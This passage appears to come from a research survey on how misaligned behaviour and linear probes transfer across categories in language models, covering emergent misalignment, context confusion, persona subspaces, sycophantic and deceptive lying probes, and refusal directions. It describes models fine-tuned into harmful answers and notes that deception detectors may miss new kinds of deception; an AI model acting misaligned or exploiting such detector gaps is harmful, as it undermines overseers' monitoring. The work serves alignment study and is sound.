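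No copy was trained only on helpful examples to serve as a noise floor, although such training seems unlikely to account for falls of more than 50 points. The significance tests treated five answers to the same prompt as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results. Intervals based on resampling the prompts avoid this problem and still show a clear improvement.

The training category also mattered. Under all four sets of principles, the copies trained on illegal activity were safer overall (9.5 to 19.4 per cent harmful) than those trained on harassment (18.5 to 35.8 per cent). With only two trained categories, the matrix has two rows, too few to test a category map. Del Pinal and colleagues call for many more combinations.

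### Comparing the matrix with a category map

With enough rows, we can correlate the values in the off-diagonal cells with the distances between their categories. Twelve categories give 132 ordered pairs, but those pairs come from only 12 fine-tuned copies. If one copy learns the behaviour unusually strongly, all 11 of its off-diagonal cells tend to rise together, but an ordinary significance test would treat them as independent.

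A permutation test takes account of this. We keep the transfer matrix fixed, shuffle the category names in the distance table so that its rows and columns move together, and recalculate the correlation. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a correlation at least as strong as the real one. When both tables contain distances, this is called the Mantel test. The quadratic assignment procedure (QAP) is the general form, which also covers directed pairs. Four categories have only 24 possible orderings, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.04. With three categories it is 0.17, so no result could be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

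Tests that rely on shuffling can still give false positives. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables that each varied smoothly across a landscape. With strong smoothness and 50 sites, the Mantel test's false positive rate was 25 to 40 per cent instead of the intended 5 per cent, because shuffling also destroyed the smoothness of the shuffled variable. Adding geographical distance as a control barely helped. The same could happen here if activations and transfer both vary gradually with something else, such as prompt length. *A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation* (2016) adds that the Mantel test detects correlation between distances, not dependence in general. A null result would therefore leave open whether transfer depends on a shared direction.

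Differences in difficulty are a more immediate problem. In this invented example, the cells give the rise in harmful answers in percentage points:

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | Tested on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 40 | – | 40 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 40 | – | 10 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 40 | – |

The training category makes no difference. D is harder to change, perhaps because its prompts offer little opportunity for harm. Now suppose that A, B and C are close together on the map and D is equally far from all three. Distance does not explain the weaker transfer to D, because the behaviour spreads from D to A at full strength over the same distance. Yet the correlation between distance and transfer is −0.58, which could be mistaken for evidence that behaviour spreads less to distant categories.

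A permutation test might not reveal the mistake. If nine easy categories are close together and three hard ones are far from every other category, only one of the 220 ways of choosing the three distant categories gives such a strong correlation, so p ≈ 0.005. The association is real, but it is between how isolated a category is and how hard its behaviour is to change.

The remedy is to give each category its own effect as a source and as a target:

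$$M_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \beta d_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the change on category $j$ after training on $i$, and $\mu$ is the overall level. The term $a_i$ is high if training on $i$ spreads widely, $b_j$ is high if $j$ is easy to change, $d_{ij}$ is the distance on the map, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta$ shows whether distance explains anything beyond the two categories' general tendencies. In the table above, a low target effect for D reproduces every cell without a distance term. But that table can't determine $\beta$. If A, B and C are equally close together and D is equally far from all three, a source effect and a target effect for D can together reproduce any effect of distance, so estimating $\beta$ requires a map with more varied distances. The method is conservative. If D were hard to change because it was isolated, its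 target effect would absorb that effect of distance too.

Dekker and Krause (2026), in *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression*, measured how much these effects matter in simulated networks of 20 to 100 members, where the outcome was a count, such as messages sent. A standard test without permutation rejected a true null hypothesis up to 96 per cent of the time. Once the model included sender and receiver effects, the false-positive rate was between 3.5 and 7.0 per cent in every condition, and the chance of detecting a real effect rose from at most 32 per cent to at least 99.9 per cent. Transfer matrices are smaller and contain percentages, so these exact figures won't apply to them, but the problem has the same structure.

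Source and target effects are large in real transfer data. Askin and colleagues report enough results for Qwen3-14B students to fill a small matrix, with the teacher's category in the rows and the percentage of harmful answers in the cells:

| Teacher's category | Medical tutoring | Medical advice | Finance tutoring | Sports summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 74.8 | 45.2 | 25.8 |
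| Medical advice | 44.2 | 87.5 | 28.0 | 4.5 |
| Finance tutoring | 53.0 | 56.8 | 61.3 | 42.0 |
| Sports summaries | 8.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 | 24.5 |

A model with only source and target effects accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in the 12 off-diagonal cells. A model this flexible would account for about half the variation in random numbers, but the remaining 9 per cent still leaves little for a map to explain. Some of the source effect may come from how the researchers built the data. They accepted training answers with alignment scores of up to 40 for summarisation and up to 30 for the other tasks, so the summary teachers learned from milder examples.

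These four categories also do not reproduce the task pattern by themselves. After allowing for source and target effects, transfer between medical tutoring and medical advice is 8 to 9 points higher than expected, while transfer between medical and finance tutoring is 3 to 4 points lower than expected. Askin and colleagues note that advice and tutoring transfer strongly to each other, possibly because both can involve telling the user directly what to do. Their conclusion about tasks rests on the full matrices, which contain only four tasks, and on the artificial data.

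The most demanding test is to predict transfer to and from a category that was not used to fit the model. We leave out the category's row and column, estimate $\beta$ from the rest, and check whether distance predicts the missing cells better than an average does. Leaving out single cells is too easy a test, because the other cells in the same row and column can be used to estimate the source and target effects, so a model could predict well without using distance.

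### When transfer is stronger in one direction

Behaviour can transfer more strongly in one direction between two categories than in the other, and so can probes. The distance between the categories is the same in both directions, so it cannot account for this difference. In the Qwen3-14B matrix, training on medical tutoring produced 74.8 per cent harmful answers on medical advice, while training on medical advice produced 44.2 per cent on medical tutoring, a gap of 31 points.

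An early experiment posted on an online forum found similar asymmetries in Babbage and Davinci, two outdated GPT-3 models. For each pair among eight tasks, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 200 examples of the first task and then 10 of the second, and compared the result with fine-tuning on the 10 alone. In both models, training on addition helped subtraction much more than the reverse. Training on translation helped with a set of questions labelled "faith", but training on the faith questions either did not help translation or made it worse.

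The same experiment suggests where some of the asymmetry comes from. Training on almost anything improved performance on the faith questions, which is a target effect. A commenter also pointed out that Davinci probably already did well on many of the tasks, so it had less room to improve. The experiment measured task skill rather than harmful behaviour, but a high starting rate leaves less room for harmful behaviour to increase too. In the study of context confusion, Llama models already had a high rate of misaligned answers on physical safety, and fine-tuning raised it by at most 6.3 points.

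Source and target effects can make a matrix asymmetric even when the specific relation between each pair of categories is symmetric. In the Qwen3-14B matrix, they predict a gap of 29 points between the two directions for medical tutoring and medical advice, almost all of the observed 31. Three categories are enough to check whether anything else is needed. If the remaining relation is symmetric, then going round the three in either direction must give the same total:

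$$M_{AB} + M_{BC} + M_{CA} = M_{BA} + M_{CB} + M_{AC}$$

The totals for medical tutoring, medical advice and finance tutoring are 155.8 and 146.2. The difference of 9.6 is less than twice its sampling error of about 6, so a symmetric map combined with source and target effects could still fit these three categories.

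## When does a probe trained on some categories work on others?

Each row of a transfer matrix requires fine-tuning a separate copy of the model. Probe transfer takes much less compute to measure, because researchers can record activations from the original model once, train a probe on each category and test it on all the others. The results can show whether a property such as falsehood or harmfulness is encoded the same way in two categories, as the shared-direction account of generalisation assumes.

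### Holding out whole conditions

Neuroscientists have studied the same problem in animals. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. The correct response, and whether it earned a reward, depended on the image and on which of two contexts was in force, so there were eight conditions. The context switched without warning after 50 to 70 trials.

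The usual way to test whether neurons encode the context is to train a linear classifier on some trials from all eight conditions and test it on the remaining trials. Bernardi and colleagues used a harder test, *cross-condition generalisation performance*, which keeps whole conditions out of the training data:

1. Choose a variable, such as context, that divides the conditions into two groups.
2. Set aside at least one condition from each group.
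3. Train a linear classifier on the other conditions.
4. Measure its accuracy on the conditions set aside.
5. Repeat for the other ways of choosing the conditions, and average the results.

Four of the monkeys' conditions are enough to show how the two tests can give conflicting results. The positions in this table are invented, and $k$ sets how strongly the neurons' activity depends on the image.

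| Context | Reward | Image | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | A | $(1, 1, k)$ |
| First | No | C | $(1, -1, -k)$ |
| Second | Yes | C | $(-1, 1, -k)$ |
| Second | No | A | $(-1, -1, k)$ |

A classifier trained on all four conditions can always read the context from the first coordinate. Suppose instead that it is trained on only the two rewarded conditions, with the difference between them, $(2, 0, 2k)$, as its weights. It then scores the unrewarded condition $2 - 2k^2$ in the first context and the negative of that in the second. With $k = 0$, the four points form a flat square and the classifier gets both unrewarded conditions right. It still does with $k = 0.5$, where the scores are 1.5 and −1.5, although the image is now decodable too. With $k = 1$, both scores are zero and the classifier can only guess, and with a larger $k$ it gets both wrong. This happens because image A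 always accompanies the first context in the rewarded conditions, so the classifier gives weight to the image as well as the context, but the pairing is reversed in the unrewarded conditions.

Bernardi and colleagues found both patterns in neural recordings. Shortly after the image appeared, a classifier could decode the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9, but a classifier trained on some conditions performed at chance on the others. In the anterior cingulate cortex, just before neurons responded to the image, ordinary accuracy was about 0.9 and accuracy on conditions left out of training was about 0.8.

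They also trained a small artificial network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as small or large. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four, and a linear classifier could decode every one almost perfectly from the network's last hidden layer. Only the two splits that the network was trained to classify passed the cross-condition test. In this network, cross-condition performance therefore identified which distinctions mattered for the output, while separability did not.

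### True and false statements

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a similar test of how a language model encodes falsehood. The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of true and false statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional (such as facts about characters in novels) and ethical. The ethical set had about 4,000 examples, and the other sets had about 1,200 each.

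The study also included two less ordinary kinds of lie. In sycophantic lying, the model changes its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements and the study counts a true statement as the lie.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five ordinary kinds of statement also worked on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. On sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, the same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55.

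In the opposite direction, a probe trained on sycophantic lies scored 0.60 on definitional statements, and one trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary domains. A score that far below 0.5 is still informative, because reversing the probe's sign would raise it to about 0.72. The score is probably this low because the probe was trained to label true statements as lies, and so partly learned literal truth with the wrong sign.

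A single probe trained on all the domains performed about as well on each as the best individual probe. Two categories can therefore share a direction even when probes trained on one do not work on the other. A probe trained on one domain gives weight to anything that distinguishes true from false there, including features that are useless elsewhere.

To separate the general directions from the specific ones, the researchers trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a scenario about concealing insider trading. After they removed the shared directions, probes for single domains still worked well on their own domain but were near chance on the others.

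But the joint probe was trained on labelled examples from every domain, so its success doesn't show that it would work on a new one. The paper warns that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

How well a probe transfers can also depend on whether the model has been trained as a chat assistant. In the base versions of the 8B and 70B Llama models, probes trained on the ordinary domains other than ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.59 for the 8B model and 0.62 for the 70B model. Two pairs of Qwen-2.5 models showed the same drop only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily, so the effect may partly depend on how they fitted the probes.

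### Why plain cosine similarity can mislead

If two probes rely on the same code, their weight vectors should point in similar directions. Yet the plain cosine similarity between probes in Llama-3.3-70B explained only 56 per cent of the variation in cross-domain AUROC ($R^2 = 0.56$). Most of the cosines were near zero, even for pairs of domains with excellent transfer. The paper therefore weighted the comparison by the covariance of the test data:

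$$\cos_C(a, b) = \frac{a^\top C\, b}{\sqrt{(a^\top C\, a)\,(b^\top C\, b)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two probes' weight vectors, and the covariance matrix $C$ records how much each coordinate of the test activations varies and how the coordinates vary together. This *Mahalanobis cosine similarity* explained 98 per cent of the variation.

The formula is less exotic than its name. The covariance between two probes' scores on the test data is $a^\top C\, b$, so the whole expression is just the correlation between their scores. Take the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and let the two coordinates vary independently with variances of 9 and 1. The plain cosine is 0, because the directions are perpendicular. The weighted version is

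$$\frac{9 - 1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.8$$

Both probes get most of their score from the first coordinate, where the data vary most, so they rank examples similarly.

This problem is severe in large models. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 coordinates, but the test data varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. A probe's weights along the remaining directions hardly affect its scores but count fully in the plain cosine, so two nearly equivalent probes can look unrelated.

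Plain cosine can also overstate how similar two directions are. The vectors $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but if the two coordinates are independent with variances 1 and 100, the scores along these vectors are uncorrelated. Clusters based on plain cosine, such as Maruyama and Pace's for seven kinds of harm, might therefore change if the cosine were weighted by variance.

The weighted cosine is more useful for explaining probe transfer than for predicting it in practice. Calculating it requires a probe trained on the test domain, which takes labelled examples from that domain. Researchers who have those examples can test the first probe on them directly. The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores, so it should closely match AUROC when the second probe classifies its own domain almost perfectly.

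The paper also tested the formula on artificial data drawn from five kinds of distribution. The weighted cosine explained 95.7 to 99.9 per cent of the variation in AUROC, while the plain cosine explained 1.2 to 55.3 per cent. These simulations suggest that the relation doesn't depend on one kind of distribution, but they don't show how language models represent truth.

### Two reasons to refuse

Probe transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals of questions the model cannot answer with refusals of requests it should not fulfil. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. One prompt in a set might ask for a fictional person's phone number and another for a real private individual's, and each had a near-identical control that the model should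 answer. They tested six models: instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and a copy of each trained further on both kinds of refusal.

Son and colleagues trained probes to tell the refused prompts from their controls. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models, and chance is 0.5.

| Probe trained on | Tested on knowledge refusals | Tested on safety refusals |
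|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals | 0.947–0.962 | 0.580–0.631 |
| Safety refusals | 0.805–0.863 | 0.816–0.861 |

In four of the six models, the safety probe was slightly more accurate on knowledge refusals than on safety refusals, the type it was trained on. The knowledge probe was excellent on knowledge refusals but only a little better than chance on safety refusals.

Some of this gap arises because knowledge refusals are easier to detect. To adjust for this, we can divide each transferred probe's accuracy above chance by the accuracy above chance of the probe trained on the target type. This ratio is 66 to 80 per cent for safety probes and 24 to 39 per cent for knowledge probes, so most of the asymmetry remains. The asymmetry also appeared in two newer models and in a second set of prompts.

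Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals depend more on a component that both types share. A simpler explanation, compatible with theirs, lies in the prompts. Many of the unanswerable questions mention something invented, so a probe can do well on them by detecting unfamiliar names, which doesn't help with a request about a real person.

The two refusal directions had a plain cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike, which is very high for vectors with thousands of dimensions. But this cosine is the same whichever category the probe is trained on, so it cannot explain the asymmetry. The covariance-weighted cosine could explain it, because it depends on which category supplies the test data. The threshold may also contribute, because Son and colleagues report accuracy rather than AUROC, and a threshold fitted to knowledge refusals could be wrong for safety refusals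 even if the direction were right.

### From grammar to task preferences

Grammar is one of the clearest cases of broad transfer. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested 25 models, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, on 40 sets of English sentences, each covering one grammatical contrast, such as a type of verb agreement. They trained each probe on one set, using only the difference between the average activations of its grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and tested it on all 40.

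At the last token of the sentence, the share of successful combinations ranged from 7.8 per cent in the smallest model, Pythia-14m, to 94.4 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out the combinations from the same grammatical phenomenon barely changed the success rates. The bar for success was low, since a probe had to beat one trained on shuffled labels by only five percentage points. Even so, other checks suggest that the probes detected grammar rather than general oddness:

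- Grammar probes succeeded in 55.9 per cent of tests on grammar, but in only 11.2 per cent of tests on other properties, such as plausibility and truth.
- Li and Kim also trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. This reduced average accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model.

Probes for language proficiency transferred much less well. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict learners' levels from their essays. They used seven embedding models, which convert texts into vectors, and nine collections of essays in seven languages. They scored the probes by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement with the official levels, and about 0 means chance agreement. The average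 fell from 0.587 when the test essays came from the same collections as the training essays to 0.379 when they came from a collection not used in training.

The likely cause is that the collections were easy to tell apart. They differed in language, topic, type of exam and mix of levels. Only two of the 806 Italian essays, for example, were above the lower intermediate level, while one of the English collections had just one essay below it. A probe can therefore predict the level well from the collection alone, without measuring the quality of the writing. Here, separability probably made generalisation worse, because it gave the probe a shortcut that failed on new data.

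The fall somewhat overstates the probes' failure. The score of a baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length also fell, from 0.446 to 0.336, so the second test was harder for any method. One collection graded essays by the level of the student's course and another by recruited judges' rankings, so even a perfect measure of proficiency would not match all the labels. But these difficulties do not readily explain why the probes' lead over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

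Probes for task preferences fell between these two cases. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research report posted online, Gemma-3-27B repeatedly chose which of two tasks to do. The researchers used these choices to give each of 10,000 tasks a preference score, then trained a probe to predict the score from the model's activations on the task alone. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the scores of new tasks, and 0.82 when the researchers trained the probe on 11 topics and tested it on a twelfth.

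Topic alone cannot explain that result. Predictions from a separate text-embedding model had a correlation of only 0.35 on held-out topics, and those from Gemma's base version had 0.63. But training on 11 topics is an easier test than training on one, because a feature that predicts preferences in one topic is likely to fail in some of the other ten, so the probe is less likely to rely on it.

The same probe did less well when the model played characters with different tastes. The correlation was about 0.73 for a lover of beauty and for a practical Midwesterner, 0.38 for a villain, and −0.16 for a sadist whose favourite tasks were harmful requests. Yet a probe trained on the villain's choices reached 0.68 on the sadist's. With the training set fixed at 2,000 tasks, the average correlation rose from 0.49 when the probe was trained on one character to 0.67 when it was trained on three. The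 joint truthfulness probe similarly benefited from varied training data.

Another approach is to restrict what a probe can learn. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions in honest and deceptive roles, such as whistleblower and spin doctor, and did the same for flatterers and critics. They averaged the activations for each role, found the main directions in which the roles differed, and trained probes only on coordinates along the first three directions. A probe with three inputs is far less able to fit the peculiarities of one dataset than a probe with thousands.

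Across five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, this improved most transfers between datasets, especially those that had been weak. Some probes became worse on the dataset they were trained on. The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, with good transfer within each and poor transfer between them. Individual results are imprecise because the sycophancy test sets had only 22 to 40 examples. With 11 positive and 11 negative examples, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.11. The pattern was broadly similar in a larger model with 8 billion parameters.

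### From a shared code to behaviour

When a probe transfers, the two categories share a code for the property, but the model may not use that code to produce its output. Some probes succeed where behaviour fails. Bernardi and colleagues tested for a link with behaviour by comparing the monkeys' correct and incorrect trials. Cross-condition performance for context was significantly lower on incorrect trials in all three brain areas, by 0.065 to 0.107, but ordinary decoding accuracy did not fall significantly.

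The data don't establish that ordinary accuracy and cross-condition performance differ in their relation to behaviour, so we can't conclude that behaviour depends on the shared code rather than on separability alone. Ordinary accuracy also fell on average, by 0.053 to 0.069. In the two prefrontal areas it fell nearly as much as cross-condition performance, but the fall missed significance because the estimates were about three times as noisy.

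Steering is a more direct test, but its effects have often been modest. In the task-preference experiment, adding the probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's shifted the model's choices by about 17 per cent. The researchers used only pairs of tasks between which the model had no firm preference, and random directions had no measurable effect.

The truthfulness study steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the gap in log-probability between a correct and an incorrect answer. Directions specific to one domain widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. One reason may be that the general direction also captured sycophancy, which has little to do with factual questions.

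A direction can strongly affect behaviour on a category even when its probe transfers poorly to that category. Son and colleagues gave a Llama model extra refusal training, first on knowledge and then on safety. Adding either the knowledge direction or the safety direction made the model refuse many more of the harmless control prompts for both categories, even though the knowledge probe classified safety-related prompts poorly. Because the model was trained on both kinds of refusal, this result doesn't show whether the behaviour itself transfers. To test that, they would have to train a copy on knowledge refusals alone and count how many harmful requests it refuses.

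## Can activations measured before fine-tuning forecast where a behaviour will spread?

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports some of the most direct tests of whether activations measured before fine-tuning can forecast where a behaviour will spread, on individual questions instead of whole categories. The researchers used two instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one general and one specialised in programming. They fine-tuned the general model on risky financial advice and tested it on 1,414 everyday questions. They fine-tuned copies of the programming model on either risky financial advice or insecure code, and tested both on 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark. They sampled 50 or 100 answers per question, and a language model scored each answer from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless).

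### Predicting which questions get harmful answers

Before fine-tuning, the researchers recorded the model's final-layer activation $a_i$ for each test question, without an answer. This was either the activation at the question's last token or the average over all its tokens. They projected $a_i$ onto 150 random directions $d_j$ and squared the results, which gave 150 numbers $(a_i\cdot d_j)^2$ per question. They then fitted a lasso (a linear regression that sets many of its weights to zero) to predict each question's average score after fine-tuning from these numbers. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the lasso explained on questions it was not fitted to.

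| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Last token | Average of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | Everyday questions | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Risky financial advice | Harmfulness benchmark | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Insecure code | Harmfulness benchmark | 0.38 | 0.22 |

When the researchers shuffled the scores, $R^2$ fell to just below zero, and none of 200 shuffles matched the real result. On the everyday questions, the typical error was 19.7 points with averaged activations and 26.5 points with a forecast that gave every question the same score. Activations also did better than a simple behavioural predictor, the scores of Qwen's base version, which has had no instruction tuning. Those scores correlated at only about 0.30 on average with the fine-tuned models' scores, which corresponds to about 9 per cent of the variation.

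The original model's activations therefore contain information about which questions will draw harmful answers. But the lasso was fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on the other questions, so this method requires fine-tuning and testing the model first. The lasso also predicted the final score, not the change in score, so some of its success may come from questions that the original model already answered badly.

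The lasso did not use the activations of the training prompts either. In the terms of the earlier regression, it predicts target effects, which describe how easily each question turns harmful. It does not measure how a training category relates to a test category.

### Overlap between training and test prompts

A separate analysis in the same paper brings in the training prompts. The researchers found the 128 principal components of the training prompts' activations in the original model, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. They then measured how much of a test prompt's activation lies within these directions:

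$$\text{overlap}(x) = \frac{\lVert P(a_x - \mu)\rVert}{\lVert a_x - \mu\rVert}$$

Here $a_x$ is the test prompt's activation, $\mu$ is the average training activation, and $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the span of the 128 directions. If $a_x - \mu$ were $(3, 4)$ and the training prompts varied only along the first coordinate, the overlap would be $3/5 = 0.6$.

The researchers calculated how fine-tuning had shifted each prompt's activations. They rebuilt each test prompt's shift from the average and principal components of the training prompts' shifts, then compared the rebuilt and actual shifts by cosine similarity. With 128 components and last-token activations, the similarity averaged about 0.7 to 0.9. Fine-tuning had moved the test prompts' activations in much the same directions as the training prompts', though the match was closer for some test prompts than for others.

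Overlap before fine-tuning predicted which ones would follow. The table shows the share of variation in shift similarity that a levelling-off curve explained, averaged over the three fine-tuned models. The control used overlap with random directions instead of the training prompts' components.

| Layer | Activation | Training components | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Last token | 84% | 3% |
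| 32 | Average of tokens | 25% | 9% |
| 64 (final) | Last token | 26% | 4% |
| 64 (final) | Average of tokens | 18% | 1% |

The last token did much better at layer 32, probably because the model computes the start of its answer from that token's activation. Averaging mixes this activation with those of words that matter less to the answer. A last-token activation may also reflect the kind of answer a prompt calls for as much as its topic, which would fit Askin and colleagues' finding that harmful behaviour spread more along tasks than along domains. However, averages did slightly better in the lasso when the model had learned from financial advice.

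Random directions are a weak control. Activations of ordinary text vary mainly along a small share of the available directions, so the components of almost any set of prompts would capture more than random directions do. Using components from unrelated prompts as the control would test whether the particular training data matter.

The larger gap is that *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* does not report whether answers became more harmful on test questions with more overlap. Forecasting behaviour transfer requires that result, because similar activation shifts do not show that behaviour changed. The overlap analysis included the training prompts but not the answers, and the lasso, which did link activations to harmful answers, left out the training prompts.

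### Proper behaviour in the wrong context

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* includes both activations and behaviour. It pairs training data with test questions in three domains:

- **Gender equality.** Models learned to select animals by sex for breeding, then answered questions about the treatment of people.
- **Privacy.** Models learned to preserve and share research data, then answered questions about personal data.
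- **Physical safety.** Models learned from factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as boxing moves, then answered questions about keeping people safe.

In one training example, the answer advises a wildlife survey to keep its raw recordings, including background sounds. The matching test question asks whether a smart-home service should get consent before keeping background signals. The original Llama-3-8B recommended consent, but the fine-tuned version recommended keeping the raw household audio.

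The researchers fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) on 1,000 examples per domain, with three random seeds. The share of misaligned answers on privacy rose from 0.2–2.4 per cent to 11.9–31.2 per cent, a smaller rise than on gender equality. The table shows the change in percentage points for every combination, averaged over the four models.

| Trained on | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
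|---|---|---|---|
| Animal breeding | +37.4 | +4.5 | −4.2 |
| Research data | +1.1 | +20.2 | −4.5 |
| Dangerous acts | −0.2 | +5.4 | +8.5 |

Each matched combination has the largest rise in its column. The main exception to the narrow pattern is privacy in Llama-3.2-3B, where training on dangerous acts raised the rate from 2.4 to 13.0 per cent. No fine-tuned model exceeded 2 per cent on the eight questions commonly used to detect emergent misalignment, so a general test would not have detected the problem.

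The proposed explanation starts with the original model's activations. If a layer multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and training changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, the output changes by $h\,\Delta W$. Two prompts with similar activations will therefore shift in similar ways. For a single gradient step, the shift depends on the inner product of activations, as in the simple read-out model.

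The measurements fit this account. In the original models, the last-token activations of training prompts and matched test prompts were almost as similar to each other as those of two training prompts. Activation shifts were also much more similar between training and matched test prompts than between training prompts and unrelated prompts from two public datasets. Reducing the initial similarity lowered misalignment in most settings, which supports a causal role for that similarity.

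Shared wording could have produced the same pattern, because the researchers wrote each test question to resemble a training question. They therefore had a language model reword the test questions in three ways: sharing as few words as possible with the training questions, removing the 20 words that most encouraged the learned answers, and keeping those 20 words. Rewording reduced misalignment on privacy in all four models, especially the two Llama models, but keeping the influential words brought it back towards its earlier level. On gender equality, the reductions were large for Qwen and smaller and less consistent for Llama. On physical safety, rewording made little consistent difference.

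Particular words therefore explain only part of the transfer. The reworded questions still had the same intent and constraints, so a program that compares the meanings of texts might also have recognised the similarity without the model's activations.

### Can three pairs establish a predictor?

Three domain pairs are enough to demonstrate the effect, but not to establish that activation similarity predicts it. Three training sets can be matched with three test sets in only six ways, so the correct matching would rank first by chance one time in six. Testing four models makes each rate more reliable but adds no new pairs. The researchers also built the similarity into the matched pairs and compared those pairs only with unrelated prompts. They did not report whether activation similarity explains the differences among the six unmatched combinations.

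They did find a fourth case in Dolly, an existing collection of instructions and answers. They selected 391 examples that ask the model to choose between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. On questions about choosing between groups of people, training on these examples raised misalignment more than training on 391 random Dolly examples did.

Similar prompts are not enough for misalignment to spread. In a further control, the researchers took random Dolly examples and generated matching test questions by the same method. Misalignment rose much less, even though the pairs were similar by construction. The behaviour learned in training also has to be one that would be wrong in the new context, and activations of the prompts alone do not capture that.

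Small additions to the training data can also change the outcome. Adding 50 privacy questions with appropriate answers to the 1,000 research-data examples returned misalignment on privacy to the level of the original models. These additions work like the contrast data in the two-category example. They leave the original model's activations for the other prompts unchanged. Because they resemble the test questions more closely than anything else in the training set, a forecast based only on similarity would have predicted more transfer, but there was less.

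### Is there a shared direction of misalignment?

The same paper compared the directions that the models learned in the three domains. Each direction was a fine-tuned model's average activation on its misaligned answers minus its average activation on its aligned answers. These directions were nearly perpendicular across domains. By contrast, Soligo and colleagues (2025), whose work on emergent misalignment the paper cites, found cosine similarities above 0.8 between directions learned from different datasets.

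Nadaf (2026) argues in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that such a shared structure exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in four domains, including code and sports. To isolate the persona from the content, Nadaf gave the model an identical answer twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations then reflects who is supposed to be speaking. For each domain, the four main directions of these differences form a *persona subspace*.

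Nadaf compared the subspaces using a measure that is 1 if two coincide and about 0.0008 if they are random. The average across domains was 0.513. As with the overlap test, the random baseline is easy to exceed, and subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801. But about 82 per cent of the shared persona structure lay outside the shared style structure, so style does not account for most of it.

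Separate fine-tunes also moved activations in similar ways. An index of how much these shifts shared a direction was 0.90 across three models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, compared with 0.11 for random modifications of the same kind. Removing the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning eliminated misaligned answers, but also the narrow behaviour the model was meant to learn.

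These results conflict less than they seem to, because they fit the shared-direction expectation. Shared directions accompany broad misalignment, and nearly perpendicular ones accompany narrow transfer. The datasets in Soligo's and Nadaf's work mostly contain recklessly bad answers, which could share a direction because they suggest the same kind of speaker. The context-confusion datasets teach three different behaviours, and none of the examples is bad in its own setting.

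The comparison is still between studies that used different models, training data and ways of extracting directions. Two directions can also have a low plain cosine similarity but give nearly the same scores on real activations, as the truthfulness probes did. The best test would fine-tune one model on both kinds of data and compare the directions using one method.

### Forecasting from the first training step

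Nadaf also tested a forecast closely related to the neural tangent kernel. Let $M_i$ be the log-probability that the model gives to a harmful answer to question $i$, minus that of a harmless answer. The forecast for training data $D$ is

$$R_i = \nabla M_i(\theta)\cdot u_D, \qquad u_D = -\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L_D(\theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the original model's parameters, $L_D$ is the training loss, and $u_D$ is the direction of the first step with the optimiser Adam. A positive value means that this step makes the harmful answer relatively more likely. The calculation uses gradients, which depend on the activations and also on the answers in the training data.

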